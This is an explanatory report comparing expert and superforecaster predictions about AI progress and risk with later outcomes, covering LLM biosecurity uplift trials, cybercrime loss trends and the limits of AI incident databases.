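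Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three ratings from one company are a tiny sample, and they reflect OpenAI's judgment of its models rather than any harm the models did.

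Some forecasts from the monthly LEAP panel can also be checked already, although most of its questions have later deadlines. In late 2025, its organisers asked what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, AI would solve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant solving five.

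Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compared other forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that most forecasters thought AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but it could do so by April. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, and it scored 94% by September. Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

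AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science. Murphy and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. That forecast has a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, though it gives little information about how soon the experts expected the event. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a score of 0.86.

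These early LEAP results probably exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. If someone predicts a score of 33% for 2030, a higher score in 2026 shows that the forecast was too low, but it cannot be shown to be too high until 2030. Nearly all the forecasts that fail early are therefore underestimates. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are a fairer test. In the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed, the errors on benchmarks were smaller, and one was an overestimate.

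Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a LEAP survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. By July, the best AI systems were performing about as well as superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with a win, so the forecast remains open.

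### A biological capability that arrived early

Forecasts of AI capabilities matter most to a risk panel when its risk estimate depends on whether AI gains those capabilities. The 2025 panel's median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, one of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

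Most panellists did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most panellists expected.

The condition has come true, but that alone does not justify raising the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. A panellist who thinks a capability is at least five years away may, when told to assume it, imagine a world in which AI has improved in many other ways too. Some of the extra risk would then come from those other improvements, which have not necessarily happened.

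A later panel gives some support to this reading. After August 2025, when o3 was already known to have passed the test, the institute asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, well below 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

The earlier panel's estimates also depended heavily on safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models also had built-in protection against misuse and companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. No measurement yet shows whether these safeguards would work as well as the panel assumed.

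### The laboratory trial

AI has answered a virology test well, but a beginner may not be able to use such answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them internet access and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had internet access alone.

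The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The trial's results are consistent with AI having had any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The team had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and designed the trial to detect a gap of that size. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

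Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On a cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group typically finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

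### How well people predicted the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives their median predictions. The last column of the table divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

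| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |

The superforecasters' median estimates were closest to the true success rates and the virologists' were furthest away, with the biosecurity experts' in between. The virologists knew most about the work, but they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

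The groups rank differently by ratio. The virologists' medians imply the smallest benefit from AI, nearest to both the 0.8 in the trial and the pooled estimate of 1.4. Their main mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. The superforecasters judged beginners' failure rate more accurately, but expected AI to double the success rate. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what individuals believed. Still, an organiser building a risk model needs both a baseline and an uplift, and the group that estimates one best may not be the best at estimating the other.

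Parry and colleagues consider the ranking of the three groups robust because it stayed the same in more than 75% of random samples of the forecasters' answers. But none of the differences between groups that they tested was statistically significant. All the forecasts also concern a single trial, so a group that was lucky once would look skilful.

The trial's results are also imprecise. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. For the internet group, which didn't have AI, the plausible range is about 3% to 15%. The overall forecast of 12% for that group falls within its range, but the forecast of 27% for the AI group is above its range, so the clearest error was to expect too much help from AI.

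Three months later, after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance of the outbreak in 2028. Their estimates hardly changed: 26 lowered them, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change compared with the spread of the original estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%.

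Such a small revision is defensible because the trial tested only whether beginners could do laboratory work on their own. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), stresses that it does not show whether AI could help a team of experts design something new. The forecasters also expected a weak link between such trials and outbreaks. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only about double the risk.

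### Large gains on a computer, little in the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect in a study of 57 novices working on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three of those four.

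The two studies used similar AI models, so the difference probably has more to do with the tasks:

| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Physical tasks over eight weeks | Written, multiple-choice and programming problems, some lasting up to 13 hours |
| Measure of success | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy of the answers |
| What AI could supply | Advice that the participant had to carry out by hand | Advice, or the answer itself |
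| Result with AI | 0.8 times the success rate | 4.16 times the accuracy |

On a written problem, a novice can submit the AI model's answer. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so people sometimes lost accuracy by using the models badly. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the answer into careful physical work and notice when something has gone wrong.

A test that requires people to complete several tasks in a row can also hide real help from AI. If beginners complete three tasks 60%, 20% and 50% of the time, 6% will complete all three. If AI raises the first rate to 70% but its bad advice lowers the second to 17%, the overall rate stays at about 6%, even though AI clearly affected two of the tasks.

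The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Neither study tested such people as a separate group, so beginners' failures offer only limited reassurance to a panel that worries mainly about trained attackers.

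### Trials with newer models

The laboratory result is already old by AI standards, since four leading models came out while the trial was running. Its author at METR recommends repeating such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, and took four people more than a year. According to METR's account, such trials are limited mainly by the supply of skilled staff rather than by money.

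In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out why the AI group did so badly. They concentrated on one core task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at this stage, and only 12 went on to finish the task, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the physical part was therefore as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

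Much of the failure therefore occurred in work that AI should be good at, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This weakens the argument that beginners will fail for lack of hands-on skill, but it is a new analysis of an old trial, and nobody knows how many of the people with bad plans would have succeeded with good ones.

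New trials have so far been much smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection, describes one in which novices planned a laboratory project with the help of either Reflection's Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The sample was small, one participant's result differed greatly from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial compared two AI models, it also cannot show how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

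*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies, including two laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. Two studies from 2024 found no significant uplift, whereas a later one found ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks differed too much for these results to establish a trend. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These forecasts would be worth testing next, because people who overestimated AI's help in 2025 could now be underestimating it.

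### Cybercrime losses and software flaws

Harm from cybercrime is better recorded than harm in most subjects, because each year the FBI publishes the losses that people report to it. These rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the totals in later years under slow and rapid AI progress. The last column below shows the totals if losses kept growing at about 27% a year, their average rate since 2022.

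| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Past growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The experts' forecast for 2031 is below the trend even in the scenario where AI improves rapidly. They may be right, since few things grow by 27% a year for long. They also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in that scenario. But the participants in the 2022 tournament also had reasons to depart from the trend, and on average they would have done at least as well by following it.

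The 2026 total will provide a weak first check. Losses of $28 billion would fall between the two forecasts and close to the trend. A higher figure would not show that AI was responsible, because the total covers all cybercrime and also rises when more victims report their losses. To test the experts' view of AI, investigators would have to establish how often criminals used it and what losses they would have caused without it.

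Counts of software flaws measure harm even less directly. Clubic reported in November 2026 that the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled in a year, to over 100,000, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too, from roughly 700 to 1,400. The damage depends on which flaws are exploited, since one flaw in hospital software can matter more than a thousand in obscure programs. A higher count of recorded flaws can also reflect defenders finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them, which makes everyone safer.

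### What AI incident databases can and cannot count

Several public databases record incidents in which AI harmed someone or nearly did, such as a car crash, a wrongful arrest or a fraud that used a cloned voice. They rely heavily on news reports. Panels can use them as a source of examples, including kinds of harm the panellists had not considered.

The totals in AI incident databases are a poor guide to how common the harms are. A database cannot include a voice-cloning fraud whose victim never learned that the voice was fake, or an attack that a company kept quiet. Incidents in countries with few reporters, or in languages the editors do not read, are also likely to be missing. A strange case involving a famous chatbot may get dozens of articles, while thousands of unfair decisions by obscure software get none. Editors must also decide whether AI caused an incident or was merely present.

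Calculating a base rate also requires the amount of AI use in which incidents could have occurred. If a database records 100 incidents in a year when 100 million people use AI, and 300 in a later year when a billion do, recorded incidents have tripled but the rate per user has fallen by 70%. If journalists have also become more interested in AI, the true rate may have fallen further. Airlines can calculate accident rates because they count their flights and must report their accidents, but AI generally has no equivalent count or reporting requirement.

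For rare catastrophes, even a perfect database would be of little use yet. Hundreds of millions of people have used AI chatbots for about four years without an AI catastrophe that killed a million people. If the yearly chance of one were constant at 53%, there would still be a 5% chance of four years without any, because

(1 − 0.53)⁴ = 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the record so far therefore rules out only very high rates. It is consistent with a yearly risk of either 5% or 0.005%, and the AI systems of the next four years will differ from those of the last four.
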